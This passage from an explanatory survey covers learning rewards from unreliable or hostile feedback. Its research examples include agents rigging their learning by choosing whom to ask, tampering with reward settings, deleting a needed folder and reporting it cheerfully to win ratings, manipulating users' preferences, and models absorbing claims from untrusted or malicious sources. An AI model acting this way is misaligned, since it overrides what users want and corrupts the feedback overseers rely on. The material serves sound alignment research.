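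On the kind of data they had trained on, the larger models fell only about 1 percentage point short of models trained on correct labels. On other datasets they fell 6.4 points short, and only about 1.2 of those points came from the weak labels. The rest would have remained even if every training label had been correct. A penalty that keeps the model's internal representations close to their original state cut the 1.2 points to 0.2, but reduced the rest much less. If all the trusted labels on the shared drive concern photographs, they may not help much when the agent gets to the contracts.

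### When the minority isn't wrong

Joint estimation assumes that everyone is trying to report the same reward function. Hosseini and colleagues warn that when people legitimately want different things, reversing a dissenter's answers could override valid preferences. Their model cannot distinguish a saboteur from a colleague who wants the opposite of what the others want.

Suppose three people on a team want few files on the drive, and a fourth handles legal disputes and needs old files. After she has disagreed with the others often enough, the agent gives her a β of −1 and each of them a β of 1. It then reaches a folder and starts with a 50% belief that it should keep it. One of the three says "keep", another says "delete" and the third doesn't answer, so the belief stays at 50%. When the fourth person also says "keep", the belief falls to 27%. If the agent had also given her a β of 1, it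 would have risen to 73%. In a vote, she would only have had less influence than the majority, but here she is more likely to get what she wants by saying the opposite.

A simple precaution is never to let a β go below zero, so that the agent ignores persistent dissenters but doesn't reverse their answers. In the walking task, a hostile source's advantage over a random one disappeared with enough comparisons, so this precaution may lose little when feedback is plentiful. The agent would still ignore the colleague who handles disputes. Reversing answers is easier to defend for questions of fact, such as whether a folder contains signed contracts, than for questions about what people want.

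Having everyone answer the same questions can help an agent pick out groups with minority views, as in Crowd-PrefRL, an earlier method that Hosseini and colleagues cite. Once the agent knows that a group exists, it can learn a separate reward function for that group, but someone still has to decide whose wishes count when they conflict. Trusted labels don't settle that question either, because a label that records what most of the team wants isn't evidence of what the fourth colleague wants, and the only trusted source for that is the colleague herself.

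## Do trained models learn by themselves which sources to trust?

Ordinary training can make a neural network learn more from a source that has been reliable, even if nobody estimates how reliable any source is. The effect is small in the experiment that shows it most clearly. Models are often less discerning about claims in a prompt, and some small models move towards an answer even when the prompt says its source is always wrong. Nearly all of this evidence is about facts rather than what people want.

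Suppose a developer trains a model on a team's old notes, together with records of what happened to each project. Ana's notes agree with the records and Carl's contradict them. The developer trains the model only to predict text and doesn't give it a reliability coefficient for anyone. Later, the model trains on new notes by Ana and Carl about projects that have no records. Does it learn more from Ana's new notes than from Carl's?

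### An experiment with two random tags

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, ran a test of this kind with 4,000 famous people. They gave people aliases, meaningless strings such as "xyz", and wrote questions and answers that used the aliases. They also wrote definitions linking an alias to a person. Each definition began with a tag, another random string, which stood for its source. Training had two stages:

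1. The model trained on definitions, questions and answers. Definitions with the reliable tag always fitted the answers. One said that xyz was Cleopatra, and the answer to "What did xyz do?" was "Queen". Definitions with the unreliable tag never fitted. One said that abc was Socrates, but the answers had abc living in the United Kingdom.
2. The model then trained on definitions of new aliases, with no questions. For example, the reliable tag introduced bgn as Darwin, and the unreliable tag introduced qwe as Curie.

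The researchers then asked about the new aliases. A model that had absorbed the second definition would answer that qwe was a scientist. For the main experiment, they used Pythia, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, and repeated the procedure with 20 random seeds, each with its own aliases, tags and division of the people. The model's answers matched the definition more often when the definition had the reliable tag, a difference that Krasheninnikov and colleagues call small but significant. The gap was wider when they asked directly for the name behind an alias, although the model got fewer of those questions right.

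The second stage didn't reward the model for treating the tags differently. The model learned to predict both kinds of definition equally well, and the difference appeared only when it had to use them. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this *implicit meta-learning* because the first stage changed how the model learned in the second, though nobody designed the training to do that.

The effect was stronger in larger models. Among the Pythia models, it first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters, perhaps because smaller models contain too little information about the people to detect a wrong definition. It also appeared in Llama 2 and the larger GPT-Neo models, while results for T5, which has a different architecture, were unclear. The effect was weak in a tiny model trained from scratch on number puzzles and much stronger in a network that classified images of digits, as long as that network's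 training covered enough aliases. The effect therefore doesn't depend on earlier training on text about trustworthy sources.

It also grew with the reliability of the tags. When each tag was right half the time, the tag made no difference. When the reliable tag was right 95% of the time and the unreliable one 5%, the model absorbed false definitions from the reliable tag more than true ones from the unreliable tag. This happened even though the questions and answers in its training data contradicted those false definitions and supported the true ones.

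### Two possible mechanisms

Krasheninnikov and colleagues offer two explanations, which could both be true. The first is *gradient alignment*. Each training example has a gradient, which determines the direction in which it pushes the model's parameters. After a small training step of size η on a definition, the model's error on a related question changes by about

−η × (gradient for the definition · gradient for the question)

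where the dot is the inner product, which is positive when the two gradients point in similar directions. Learning a definition therefore helps with the question only if their gradients agree. Training on small batches of examples is known to favour parameters at which the gradients of different examples agree. In the first stage, such agreement helps the model when a definition is true and hurts it when the definition is false. The model could therefore end up with better agreement for anything that carries the reliable tag, including definitions it hasn't seen yet.

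The measurements partly support this explanation. Before the second stage began, the gradients of new definitions with the reliable tag already aligned more closely with the gradients of their questions. The effect also weakened as batches grew, and nearly disappeared when each update used almost all the data. But large batches made the model worse at every kind of question, so the batch-size result is only weak evidence for it.

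The second explanation is *selective retrieval*. The model may store definitions with different tags in slightly different places among its parameters, and learn to draw on the reliable ones when it answers. New definitions would be stored near old ones with the same tag. If the model looked up an alias's tag before answering, the tag should be detectable in its internal activity. A simple classifier could detect it when the alias came before the tag, but not when the definitions had their usual word order. Krasheninnikov and colleagues still think the model might retrieve only from where it stores the reliable definitions, without representing the tag at all.

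A more intuitive explanation is that the model learns to treat one tag as meaning "this is true" and the other as meaning "this is false". *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) similarly proposes that the model infers which source is reliable as the best explanation of its training data. It applies the same idea to *Taken out of context* (2023), where two sources made conflicting claims about how chatbots behave. Krasheninnikov and colleagues find the idea insightful but doubt it would have predicted their result, since neither stage trained the model to answer questions about the new aliases.

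One finding is hard to reconcile with any of these accounts. The second stage also included definitions with a third tag, which the model had never seen. When asked for the name behind an alias, the model did better with the new tag than with the reliable one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues don't know why. In a variant that combined the two stages, the model did better with the reliable tag. The two-stage result suggests that the model may have learned to discount a bad source more than to rely on a good one. If so, a hostile source could avoid being discounted by changing its name.

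### Sources in the prompt

An agent at work mostly meets its sources in the prompt, as web pages, files or messages. Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, gave models documents about invented government agencies, crimes and disasters, so that the models couldn't already know the facts. Each document imitated a particular website and carried its address. The prompt told the models to ignore untrustworthy sources. The table shows how often they failed with a piece of fan fiction:

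| Model | Fan fiction was the only source | It contradicted an encyclopedia | The model summarised both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71% | 7% | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 24% | 30% |
| o4-mini | 97% | 2% | 34% |
| o3 | 100% | 3% | 49% |

In the first column, the model should have declined to answer. A weak source can still supply the best available guess, so repeating the story's figure isn't absurd, but the models presented it as an answer despite an instruction not to. The summaries are harder to excuse, because OpenAI's o3 nearly always preferred the encyclopedia when the two disagreed, yet details from the fan fiction got into about half its summaries. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning stated that fan fiction isn't a factual source, but its summary included a grant programme that only the fan fiction mentioned. These models are now more than a year old.

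*Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, found the same gap between judging a source and acting on that judgement. The researchers asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, told each model that a certain news site gave a different figure, and asked again. The sites were real, with reliability scores based on several expert ratings. Across 670,000 trials, the correlation between a site's reliability and how far the models shifted their answers was 0.03, where 0 means no relationship. The correlation with the site's popularity was 0.07.

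Shifts are larger for questions with larger answers, which could hide a real relationship. But even when two sites were compared on the same question, models shifted more for the more reliable one only 51% to 52% of the time, barely above chance. Larger and newer models were better at recognising claims that would bring them closer to the truth, but no better at distinguishing sources, where GPT-5 scored 0.03, similar to the others.

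The models knew something about the sites' reliability. When Ashkinaze and colleagues had them rate each site first, their ratings correlated at 0.41 with the expert scores. Rating the site first raised the correlation between its actual reliability and the models' shifts, but only to 0.09. Telling models to weigh evidence by Bayes' rule also helped them take source reliability into account, but it made them abandon correct answers more often.

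### How far should a hint move a model?

We don't know a news site's exact error rate, so it is hard to say how far a model should have moved. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, October 2026) avoids this problem by stating the error rate in the prompt. A model answered four-option multiple-choice questions after reading that an independent predictor had chosen, say, D. The prompt said the predictor was correct with probability r and otherwise picked one of the three wrong options at random.

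If D is correct, the predictor names it with probability r. If another option is correct, it names D with probability (1 − r)/3. Bayes' rule therefore multiplies the odds of D by the ratio of the two, which changes the log-odds by

log(3r / (1 − r))

At r = 25% the predictor is guessing and the shift is zero. Below 25%, its choice is evidence *against* D. The shift plays the same role as β does when two options differ by one point of reward. Guo and colleagues estimated the models' actual shifts from 200 attempts per question:

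| Stated accuracy | Bayes' rule | Gemma 4 E2B | Qwen 3.5 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −∞ | +1.7 | +2.0 |
| 5% | −1.8 | +1.5 | +2.5 |
| 25% | 0 | +1.6 | +2.7 |
| 50% | +1.1 | +1.6 | +2.9 |
| 95% | +4.0 | +1.9 | +4.0 |
| 100% | +∞ | +2.1 | +4.4 |

If a predictor is never right, the option it names must be wrong. Yet when such a predictor named an option, Qwen's average probability of picking it rose from 49% to 79%, and Gemma's rose from 49% to 73%. Raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should have added 5.9 to the shift in log-odds, but it added 1.5 for Qwen and 0.4 for Gemma. Qwen's shift was about right at 95% accuracy and far too large at lower accuracies.

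Both models could move away from an option, as they did when a professor thought the answer was *not* D. Qwen's log-odds for D fell by 3.1 and Gemma's by 1.5. The models also ranked sources sensibly. A professor's suggestion raised the suggested option's log-odds by 3.9 for Qwen and 3.4 for Gemma, and one from the user's dog raised them by 2.4 and 2.1. A suggestion from a "malicious actor trying to mislead you" still raised them by 0.4 for both. Both models gave bad sources less weight but still moved toward their suggestions, when they should have ignored them or moved away.

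Guo and colleagues suggest that training which rewards a model for going along with hints could produce this pattern. In theory, such training adds the same amount to the suggested option's log-odds whichever source suggested it. They trained a small network this way on artificial questions, and a source that carried no information still influenced its answers considerably. This shows that the mechanism is possible, but not that it explains the pattern in Qwen or Gemma. Both are very small models, and the same test on larger ones would have been too expensive.

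### Learning from a track record

Models judge a source better when the prompt shows its track record. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Guan (2026) gave six models a 20-week log of river forecasts by two villagers. One was right 18 times and the other 10 times. An observer who started with no opinion about their accuracy would estimate it at 86% and 50%. If the river was equally likely to rise or fall, that observer should trust a new forecast from the first villager 36 points more than one from the second. The gap in the models' trust ranged from 16 points for Llama 3.3 to 41 for Qwen 3.5, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came closest to 36, at 38.

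Five of the models also gave the better forecaster 18 to 30 points more credit on other natural explanations, such as whether goat pens had caused a fever. They gave him almost no extra credit when he blamed spirits. We don't know how much credit he deserved on either subject, because his record covers only river forecasts.

The form of the record may matter too. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, measured how firmly nine models held a belief about a biased coin by showing them new tosses. A Bayesian would give 64 past tosses the same weight as 64 new ones, whether the past tosses were listed individually or summarized as totals. Depending on the model, the list carried the weight of 20 to 53 new tosses and the summary that of 9 to 151. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. When a model first wrote out the totals in its reasoning, both forms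 carried the weight of 58 to 67 new tosses. An agent might therefore weigh a colleague's record more accurately if it first counts her right and wrong answers, though the study tested only beliefs about coins.

### What about preferences?

None of these experiments trained a reward model on comparisons labelled with the name of the person who made them. The closest test is in *Correct Labels Are Not Enough* (2026). Jia and Wu trained three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions in which "(Reward: 5)" always appeared beside the correct option. When they moved the marker to a wrong option, the models chose that option 97% to 100% of the time, and an instruction to ignore the marker barely helped. Without any marker, the models still answered 72% to 78% of questions correctly.

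The models learned how reliable the marker was without being told. On a set of science questions, a model followed a misplaced marker 95% of the time if the marker had always been right in training, and 5% of the time if it had been right only half the time. Jia and Wu also trained one model on preferences, with the correct letter as the preferred response and a wrong letter as the rejected one. A misplaced marker then made a wrong option score highest on 62% of questions at one value of a training setting and 81% at another. At a third value, the measurement didn't work.

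Under Bayes' rule, a model should trust a marker that has been right thousands of times in a row. The danger is that the model keeps trusting the marker after it starts being wrong. But these markers labelled answers, not people, and the experiment involved no separate reward model.

We can therefore only infer that a reward model would learn to favour dependable annotators, and there are reasons to doubt it. Most reward models aren't given the identity of the person who made each comparison, so they can't learn to trust one person more than another. Adding names might not help, because the usual training rewards the model for predicting each person's answers, and those answers alone can't show who is right. In the experiment with tags, the questions and answers provided that evidence. With preferences, the developer would need trusted labels or a dependable majority, as explicit methods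 do. Those methods at least produce an estimate that people can inspect, such as the table of each annotator's error rates in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026).

### Whose instructions count?

A colleague may know more about the old folder than the user does and still have no authority to order its deletion. AI companies have published rules about whose instructions have authority. OpenAI's late-2025 *Model Spec* ranks the company's own rules above instructions from an application's developer, and the developer's instructions above the user's. Quoted text, attached files and tool outputs have no authority unless someone higher up grants it. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Claude should generally give the most trust to Anthropic, then to the businesses that deploy Claude, then to users, though this is not a strict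 hierarchy. Claude should treat instructions inside documents, emails and search results as information, not as commands.

Under both sets of rules, the agent should treat a note in the folder that says "delete this" as evidence about what someone wanted, not as an order. The rules don't specify how much weight that evidence should get. Guo and colleagues tested a related case by placing a suggested answer inside a mock web page and warning the model that the page was untrusted and not to rely on the suggestion. The warning reduced the suggestion's effect by 1 to 2 units of log-odds, but the suggestion still added 1.0 to 2.1 to the log-odds of the suggested answer. At the lower figure, a model that was undecided between deleting the folder and keeping it would become 73% in favour of whatever the note said.

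## Can an agent steer what it learns by choosing whom to ask?

An agent can steer what it learns if its choice of whom to ask changes the goal it ends up with. Suppose the agent on the shared drive treats the first answer it gets about the old folder as final. It already knows that the user would say "keep" and that a colleague would say "delete". As before, deleting the folder scores +10 if it is clutter and −20 if the user needs it, and leaving it alone scores 0. The agent can score at most 0 if it asks the user but 10 if it asks the colleague, so it asks the colleague. It then deletes the folder and counts this as +10, even though the user needs the folder and the true score is −20.

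An agent that uses Bayes' rule to learn a fact about the user has no reason to do this, because if it already knows what the colleague will say, it learns nothing from hearing him say it. The incentive arises when answers *determine* the reward function instead of giving evidence about it, and designers can set this up without noticing. *Rigging is a form of wireheading* describes a forum bot that earns reward for admitting users who know a secret password. This is harmless while the bot can only check passwords, but once it can also send messages, it can earn more by telling people the password and then asking them for it.

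### A child asks a parent for career advice

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses agents that learn a reward function while acting on it. In its main example, a child doesn't know whether to become a banker or a doctor, asks one parent, and takes the answer as final. Banking is the easier career to succeed in, so a child who ends up with the "banker" reward function scores 10, and one with the "doctor" reward function scores 1.

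The child chooses a plan π to maximise

V(π) = Σ P(h | π) × Σ P(R | h) × R(h)

where h is a history, meaning everything the child does and hears, and P(R | h) is the *learning process*, the rule that gives the probability of each reward function R after that history. The plan therefore affects both how well the child does and which reward function measures it.

A learning process is *unriggable* if the average reward function the agent expects to end up with,

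Σ P(h | π) × Σ P(R | h) × R

is the same for every plan π, and remains so from any later point in the history. If some plan changes that average, the process is *riggable*. A process is *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on facts that the agent can discover but not alter:

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

Here μ is one way the world might be, and P(R | μ) is a fixed rule for which reward function is right in that world. The agent can only find out which world it is in.

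The child's rule is the same throughout, and what the child believes about the parents decides which kind of process it is:

| What the child believes | If the child asks the mother | If the child asks the father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Banker | Doctor | Riggable |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently of the other | 50% banker | 50% banker | Unriggable but influenceable |
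| The parents agree, but the child doesn't know on what | 50% banker | 50% banker | Uninfluenceable |

When the parents answer independently, the child can't make banking more likely by choosing whom to ask. But in a world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child's choice of parent still determines the career. No fact about that world makes either career the right one, so the child isn't discovering anything by asking. In a comment on Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), Ryan Carey suggested an analogy with medical trials. An unriggable process is like a treatment whose effects on different patients cancel out on average, and an uninfluenceable one is like a treatment that has no effect on any patient.

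### What the agents did in a small grid

Armstrong and colleagues turned the example into a grid of twelve squares. The father is one step west of the robot's starting square, the mother two steps east, money one step north and a stethoscope one step south. The money is worth 10 under the "banker" reward function, the stethoscope is worth 1 under "doctor", and each step subtracts 0.1. The first parent the robot reaches determines its reward function. If it asks neither, it gives each reward function half the weight.

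They compared this ordinary robot with a *counterfactual* one, whose goal is whatever the mother would say if it went straight to her, whether or not it actually goes. They counted her answer as the correct goal for both. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the robots scored:

| What the parents will say | What the ordinary robot does | Reward it expects | True reward | Counterfactual robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
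| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Avoids both parents and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Unknown and independent | Asks the father and does as he says | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Unknown, but the same | Asks the father and does as he says | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When the parents disagree, the ordinary robot asks a question whose answer it already knows. Its rule counts only answers it has heard, so going straight to the money would score as half a success. The robot therefore spends four extra steps walking to the mother and back. When both parents favour medicine, asking would lower the robot's best possible score from 4.9 to less than 1, so it never asks.

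When the answers are unknown and independent, the robot asks the father because he is closer. It does well if the parents agree, which happens half the time. Otherwise, it pursues the wrong career and gets −0.3.

These "true" rewards depend on the decision to treat the mother as the authority. If Armstrong and colleagues had chosen the father, the robot that asked him would have been right every time, and the robot that scored 9.5 would have scored −0.5. The experiment also has only 36 possible states, so it is best read as a check that ordinary reinforcement learning finds these strategies when the learning rule rewards them, and it gives little evidence of how often they would turn up in practice.

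### Rigging and certain loss

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. The agent's belief about which world it is in can change, but the average of its possible later beliefs has to equal its current belief, whatever it plans to do. The average reward function therefore can't depend on the plan.

An agent that plans optimally and has an unriggable learning process never chooses one plan when another is certain to do better by every reward function it might learn. A riggable process can lead an agent to choose the worse plan. Suppose asking the mother carries a penalty of 1 point, whichever career the child ends up in, and the child knows that she will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor". The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 points is more than the 1 point available after asking the father. But if both plans are judged by the same reward function, whether banker or doctor,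 asking the father scores one point more.

Armstrong and colleagues proved that for any riggable learning process, the reward functions can be replaced with others, without changing how the agent learns, so that its best plan throws away reward with certainty. A riggable agent may not behave this badly with the rewards it actually has, but a designer who wants a guarantee for all rewards has to change the learning process.

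### Why unriggable is not enough

Suppose an agent is about to play chess, and a coin toss will decide its colour. One reward function gives it 1 point if White wins, and the other gives it 1 point if Black wins. By default, it gets the one that rewards its own side. Before the toss, it can swap the two, so that it scores when its opponent wins. Each reward function has a 50% chance with or without the swap, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent makes the swap and then deliberately loses.

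The theorem that an uninfluenceable process is unriggable has a partial converse. For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one with the same average reward function after every history, in a set of possible worlds that gives the agent the same chances of seeing everything it might see. The two processes lead to the same best plans, but the second set of worlds may be very strange. Armstrong's *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* (2021) gives an example in which a ghost possesses whichever parent the child approaches and gives its own opinion. The child would hear "banker" and "doctor" exactly as often as from two independent parents, but would now be learning a real fact, which is what the ghost thinks. The theorem therefore guarantees that the agent behaves as if it were learning some fact, but not that the fact has anything to do with what people want.

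The same post explains why being merely unriggable is fragile. Suppose the child finds the father's diary and concludes that he is 80% likely to say "banker". Asking him is now worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.2, while asking the mother is still worth 5.5, so the child has a reason to choose him. A ghost's diary would have changed the expected answer from both parents equally. An agent that reads its colleagues' files before asking them anything is in the same position as the child.

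Checking a source's honesty first can make matters worse. In *Learning and manipulating learning*, Armstrong's introduction to the 2020 paper, an AI must find out whether people prefer cake or death by asking two guards, one who always lies and one who always tells the truth. If the AI asks a guard at random and treats the answer as final, it is genuinely learning, but half the time it learns the opposite of what people want. A more careful designer might have the AI accept an answer only once it is certain which guard is honest. But suppose death is easier to provide, and the AI is almost sure that the honest guard will say "cake". It can then stop just short of certainty and never ask, or force the guard to say "death" first.

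### Learning what the person would have said

Armstrong and colleagues offer a remedy that makes any learning process uninfluenceable. The designer chooses a default plan, and the agent's goal becomes the reward function it would have learned by following that plan:

P(R | μ) = Σ P(h | default plan, μ) × P(R | h)

They give the example of an agent told to maximise the reward function that somebody wrote in an envelope an hour ago. The agent can't change what is inside. If the instruction instead refers to whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can put in a note of its own. If it refers to what the envelope *would* have contained in an hour had nobody switched the agent on, writing a note is pointless, because the note is not evidence of what somebody else would have written.

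In the folder example, the default might be to ask the user at once. The agent could still consult the colleague, but only for evidence about what the user would say. Knowing that the colleague wants the folder gone would no longer give the agent a reason to ask him.

The designer has to choose the default carefully, because it determines whose answer counts. The default has to include a question, so someone must decide whom to ask and how to word it. A seemingly neutral default such as "nobody switched the agent on" would not work, because nobody would then have asked the user about the folder, and there would be no answer to predict. Armstrong and colleagues add that the agent also needs definitions of terms such as "asking" and "parent" that it can apply to the world, a problem they leave unsolved.

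A counterfactual agent can also ignore good corrections. Suppose the default is to ask the user without showing her what the folder contains. In reality the agent lists the contents, and she spots the contracts and says "keep". The agent correctly predicts that she would have said "delete" under the default, so it deletes the folder.

That is a serious drawback, because developers keep people involved during learning so that those people can correct mistakes as they notice them. Armstrong and colleagues concede that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. The designers of an uninfluenceable process must settle a great deal in advance. Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for compromises that are almost unriggable but easier to specify and change.

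### Tracing the incentive in a diagram

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) approached the same problem with diagrams of cause and effect. Arrows run from the agent's actions to the things those actions affect, and eventually to its reward. However capable it becomes, an agent can have a reason to influence something for the sake of reward only if a path of arrows leads from one of its actions, through that thing, to the reward. Even then, the path shows only that the incentive is possible.

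An ordinary agent that people correct as it works has a path from its actions, through its future reward function, to its future reward. Everitt and colleagues call the resulting problem *feedback tampering*, and Armstrong and colleagues treat it as close to rigging. (*Tampering* here means altering the process that produces the reward. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) uses *gaming* for the manipulation it found in trained language models, because they exploited flaws in how users rate answers without lastingly changing what users want.)

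The paper's example is a grid where a user wants diamonds, but the agent's reward function mistakenly counts rocks. If the agent walks past the user, she corrects it. It can also go around her, or step on two tiles that change its reward settings. Everitt and colleagues work out what the best plan would be for agents that evaluate their plans differently:

| What the agent uses to evaluate a plan | What it does |
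|---|---|
| Whatever reward function it will have at the time | Changes its settings to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both |
| Its present reward function, allowing for the effect of later corrections | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Its present reward function, as if no correction would ever come | Walks past the user, who corrects it, and collects diamonds |
| The user's true reward function, with her correction as evidence | Goes to the user at once, then collects diamonds |
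| The reward function it would have had after going straight to the user and staying there | Collects diamonds |

The fourth and fifth agents use uninfluenceable processes. The fourth resembles the assistance games described earlier, including the off-switch game, in which the human's reward function doesn't depend on anything the robot does. The fifth is the counterfactual remedy. A commenter on Armstrong's early post *uninfluenceable agents* imagined that Stuart Russell or Dylan Hadfield-Menell would respond to the whole problem by saying that of course the learning process should depend only on how things stood at the start.

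Everitt and colleagues agree that this removes the incentive to rig, but it leaves the agent dependent on the designer's model of how people's answers reflect their wishes. If that model is wrong, the agent may dismiss a valid correction as uninformative. The counterfactual agent needs no such model. It can learn from experience how people respond, provided they would respond the same way under the default plan. Both agents still have a reason to gather information, and nothing in the diagram rules out interrogating the user against her will to get it.

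Everitt and colleagues also suggest a way to let people keep the ability to correct the agent's learning process. The agent learns by an uninfluenceable process, but plans as if nobody will replace that process. It then has no reason to stop people from replacing it, and if the counterfactual causes problems, they can switch to a simpler one. But the agent also has no reason to protect its learning process from accidents. The argument also assumes that the agent's reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people can inspect the reward function, the agent might gain by changing it to look more cooperative.

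This partly answers the worry about correction, at least in theory. Everitt and colleagues left it to later work to turn these designs into practical algorithms and test them where tampering is possible.

### When the person changes too

An uninfluenceable learning process needs to learn about a fact that the agent's actions don't change, and what the user wants may not be such a fact. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food and later asks it to order fast food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. She would then be truly satisfied with an outcome that would have horrified her earlier self.

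To study such cases, they treat the person's reward function as part of the situation, so it can change over time and in response to the agent. Two of their examples show how hard it is to decide which version of a person should count.

Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, and rates his first exposure at −100. That exposure changes his preferences, and he rates each later one at +100. A system that maximizes the sum of the ratings he gives at each step will show him conspiracy theories if it plans at least three steps ahead, since −100 + 100 + 100 is positive.

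In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek has a great ambition to be a poet but doesn't act on it. If his assistant persuades him to become one, he will hate it.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a flaw in each:

| Whose judgement the agent serves | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person as they are at each moment | The agent converts Bob |
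| The person as they are at the end | Any manipulation is acceptable if the person approves afterwards |
| The person as they were at the start | The agent holds people to views they would have outgrown, and makes Derek a poet |
| The person as they would have been without the agent | The agent can't help people improve their preferences, and still makes Derek a poet |
| The person at each moment, but the agent may not change how they develop | There is often nothing useful it may do |
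| The person at each moment, with no planning ahead | The agent is less capable and still serves clickbait |
| One version of the person that the designer considers correct | The designer has to choose, and the agent may still change the person |
| Every version, each of which must be at least as well off as if the agent did nothing | Doing nothing may be the only option left |

They say standard RLHF comes closest to serving the person's preferences at the end, because annotators judge a response after it has affected them.

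The objective based on what the person would have been without the agent is close to the counterfactual remedy. Derek's case shows that this remedy can fail to protect the person even though it makes the learning process uninfluenceable. Without the assistant, Derek would have gone on wanting to be a poet. The assistant learns this correctly, can't alter it, and acts on it, but the real Derek is miserable.

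Better questions about current preferences wouldn't solve this. Carroll and colleagues assume that the agent already knows every reward function a person could come to have and how each of its actions would change the person's reward function. That knowledge doesn't settle which version of the person to serve. They acknowledge that their examples are simple and that "doing nothing" is hard to define for a real system, but the examples are enough to show that each objective can fail.

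Their own proposal is the last objective in the table, which permits influence only when every version of the person would be at least as well off. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that it would often recommend inaction, and argue that influence is unavoidable because people partly form their preferences while answering questions about them. They cite the finding that people judge a medical treatment more favourably when told how many patients survive than when told the equivalent number who die. An agent with only one person to ask could therefore still steer the answer through its wording. For example, "Shall I remove a folder nobody has opened for fourteen months?" and "Shall I destroy the only copy of these files?" may be about the same folder. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the concern to whole populations, where changes can emerge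 that are hard to predict from models of individuals.

Kanwal and Tran propose that the agent maximise its estimate of a person's well-being within limits on how it may change them. For instance, one limit covers conflict between short-term wants and long-term values, and another covers how much the person would regret the result at the end. The limit on regret wouldn't protect Bob, who is happy as a conspiracy theorist. Protecting him would take a separate limit on manipulation, and someone would have to decide how much change in a person is too much. Kanwal and Tran offer the mathematics as a starting point and don't say where to set the limits.

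## What happens when the agent's own behaviour corrupts the feedback?

An agent that can affect its own feedback tends to learn whatever earns good feedback, even if that leaves people worse off. Suppose the user rates the agent after each session on the shared drive. It deletes the old folder and sends her a cheerful message about the 40 gigabytes it has freed. She doesn't know the client's files were in there, so she gives it five stars, and training makes the agent more likely to do it again. The user's reward function hasn't changed, but her feedback no longer matches it. This differs from a riggable learning process, where the agent's choices change which reward function it ends up with.

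### When any reading could be wrong

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, give each situation, or state, a true reward R(s) between 0 and 1. The agent sees only

observed reward in s = C_s(R(s))

where C_s is the corruption in that state. In most states C_s changes nothing. But in one of their examples, a cleaning robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor, so that it reads 1 whatever the true reward is. Repeated readings don't help, as they would with careless answers, because the sensor makes the same error each time.

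If corruption can take any form, no agent can be sure of doing well. Everitt and colleagues proved that every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. The proof pairs each world with a mirror image, where a state whose true reward was R(s) has true reward 1 − R(s). Corruption makes the observed rewards identical, so the agent behaves the same way in both worlds. Suppose that over 100 steps the best plan earns 90 and the worst earns 10. An agent that earns 90 in one world earns 10 in its mirror image, where the best plan also earns 90. The safest choice is to earn 50 in both, 40 less than the best plan. For a similar reason, an agent that estimates its sources' reliability from their answers alone cannot tell whether they tend to be right or wrong.

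The robot could leave the shower and bake cakes instead, but it can't rule out that the reward for cakes is the corrupt one and the shower really is as good as its reward indicates.

An agent can do badly even when the corruption is limited to a few states. Everitt and colleagues considered worlds in which as few as two states may be corrupt, most states are fairly rewarding, and the agent can reach any state and stay there. They studied one agent that maximises the observed reward and another that treats it only as evidence of the true reward, as in an assistance game. With 100 states that might be corrupt, either agent's average regret can reach 0.99 out of a possible 1. The second agent explores every state and settles on the one its evidence favours, but in some possible world that state is the worst of all, and no further observation would reveal this.

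### Checking one state from another

The robot can't detect the fault because it learns about the shower only while standing in it. With *decoupled feedback*, it can also learn about a state from elsewhere, for example by asking someone in the kitchen whether showering is useful. Suppose it can hear about all three rooms from each room, and knows that at most one room corrupts what it hears:

| Where the robot is | Reward reported for the kitchen | For the hall | For the shower |
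|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hall | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shower | 0 | 0 | 1 |

An ordinary reinforcement learner sees only each room's report about itself: 1 for the kitchen, 0 for the hall and 1 for the shower. The kitchen and the shower look equally good, and the learner can't tell whether any of the reports is false. With all nine reports, the robot can take a majority vote on each room. The kitchen's and the hall's reports both give the shower 0, and those two rooms can't both be corrupt. Reports from two rooms wouldn't always be enough, because if they conflicted the robot couldn't tell which to believe.

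Everitt and colleagues proved that an agent can learn every true reward in a finite expected time if it can observe each state either

- from at least one state that is known to be safe, or
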